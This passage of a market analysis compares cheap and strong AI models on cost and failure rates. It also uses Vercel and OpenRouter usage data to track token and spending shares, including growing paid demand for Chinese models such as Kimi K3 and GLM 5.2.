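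The gap looks smaller when measured in time. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. Both measures can be right because the leading models have been improving quickly, so a model that matches the best of three months ago can still be well behind the current best. Raschka's estimate uses the same Artificial Analysis scores, so it is not independent evidence.

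A three-month delay matters a great deal for tasks that only the newest models can complete, but very little for work that models could already do well in the summer.

### Dividing work between cheap and strong models

A more expensive model can be worth its price if it fails less often. The agent job from the earlier example costs about 3 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at peak times and 50 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. If DeepSeek's model failed at one job in ten and Opus at one in twenty, Opus would cost an extra $47 per hundred jobs and avoid five failures. Opus would then be the better choice if each failure cost more than about $9.40.

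In general, the stronger model is worth buying if

*F* × (*p*<sub>cheap</sub> − *p*<sub>strong</sub>) > *c*<sub>strong</sub> − *c*<sub>cheap</sub>,

where *F* is the cost of a failure, *p* is each model's failure rate and *c* is its price for the job. If an automatic test catches the mistake and the agent can simply try again, a failure may cost only a few cents. If an engineer has to spend an hour finding the mistake, it costs far more than $9.40. A company with both kinds of work would save money by using both models, with the cheap one probably processing most of the tokens.

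The available data support this account fairly well. In April, customers with high-volume workloads on AI Gateway used more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. In July, DeepSeek more than tripled its share of the tokens for personal assistants, while Google's share fell by more than half. Back-office agents, which presumably handle jobs where mistakes have worse consequences, used the most expensive tokens, and their share of spending was about two and a half times their share of tokens.

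Short requests on OpenRouter also go mostly to inexpensive models. OpenRouter lists the leading models in its shortest context category, around 10,000 tokens, for the week of 19 October. Two are versions of a model from the company TypeSafe. The rest are GLM 5.3 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and four versions of DeepSeek's Flash models, which are all their developers' cheap models. No version of Claude is on the list. The list is far from complete, since about 2 billion requests went to models that OpenRouter does not name.

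The division appears even within a single type of work. In coding, the largest use of AI Gateway, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Some companies may give simple coding jobs to DeepSeek and difficult ones to Claude, while others may use only one of the two. Platform-wide totals don't show which companies do which, but the large number of models in a typical workload suggests that the first practice is common.

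Lindy moved its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 to save money, so the two competed directly for at least one customer. Vercel's argument that customers first decide how capable a model they need and then compare prices among models at that level, so that DeepSeek and Opus "were never competing," is therefore too strong. As cheap models improve, customers will need the expensive ones for less of their work.

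Many customers kept paying high prices for the best models, as Tunguz (2025) expected, but this did not protect the cheaper American models from competition. Writing about OpenRouter's 2025 study, Tunguz concluded that developers of closed models didn't need to compete on price because they had won the customers who pay. Within eight months, OpenAI had cut the price of Luna by 80 percent.

### Chinese models in difficult, paid work

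Until the summer, Chinese models gained tokens on AI Gateway but little revenue. In May, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent, while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models processed 29 percent of tokens in June but received less than 4 percent of spending.

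In July, by contrast, open-weight models (Vercel counts those of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) reached 36 percent of tokens and 8.6 percent of spending. Almost none of the new revenue went to DeepSeek. More than 90 percent of the growth in the group's share of spending came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

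Both models are for agents that work on long tasks. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and requests to it used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to the earlier Kimi K2.5. By the end of the month, they were as long as requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Long requests aren't necessarily difficult, since much of their text may be repeated. But these customers could have used DeepSeek for a small fraction of the price, so they must have thought the more expensive models did the work better.

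Vercel says the demand for Kimi K3 was new because usage of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly. This rules out a simple switch from one Kimi model to another, but some of the work could have moved from Google's or another competitor's models. The four largest American developers' combined share of spending fell from at least 93 percent in earlier months to 89 percent, and Google accounted for most of the decline.

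Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61 to 65 percent that month despite competition from the new Chinese models, although its share of tokens fell from 32 to 30 percent. Part of the increase in spending share came from Claude Fable 5, which returned on 1 July after the export-control suspension and soon accounted for 13.2 percent of all spending. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Customers were therefore spending more on both the strongest American model and the strongest Chinese models.

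OpenRouter's figures from the autumn also show demand for the more capable Chinese models. GLM 5.3, whose list price is about nine times that of GLM 5.3 Flash, processed 5.19 trillion tokens in one week of late October and ranked tenth. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, was eighth by tokens in the last full week of November, and its usage was still growing.
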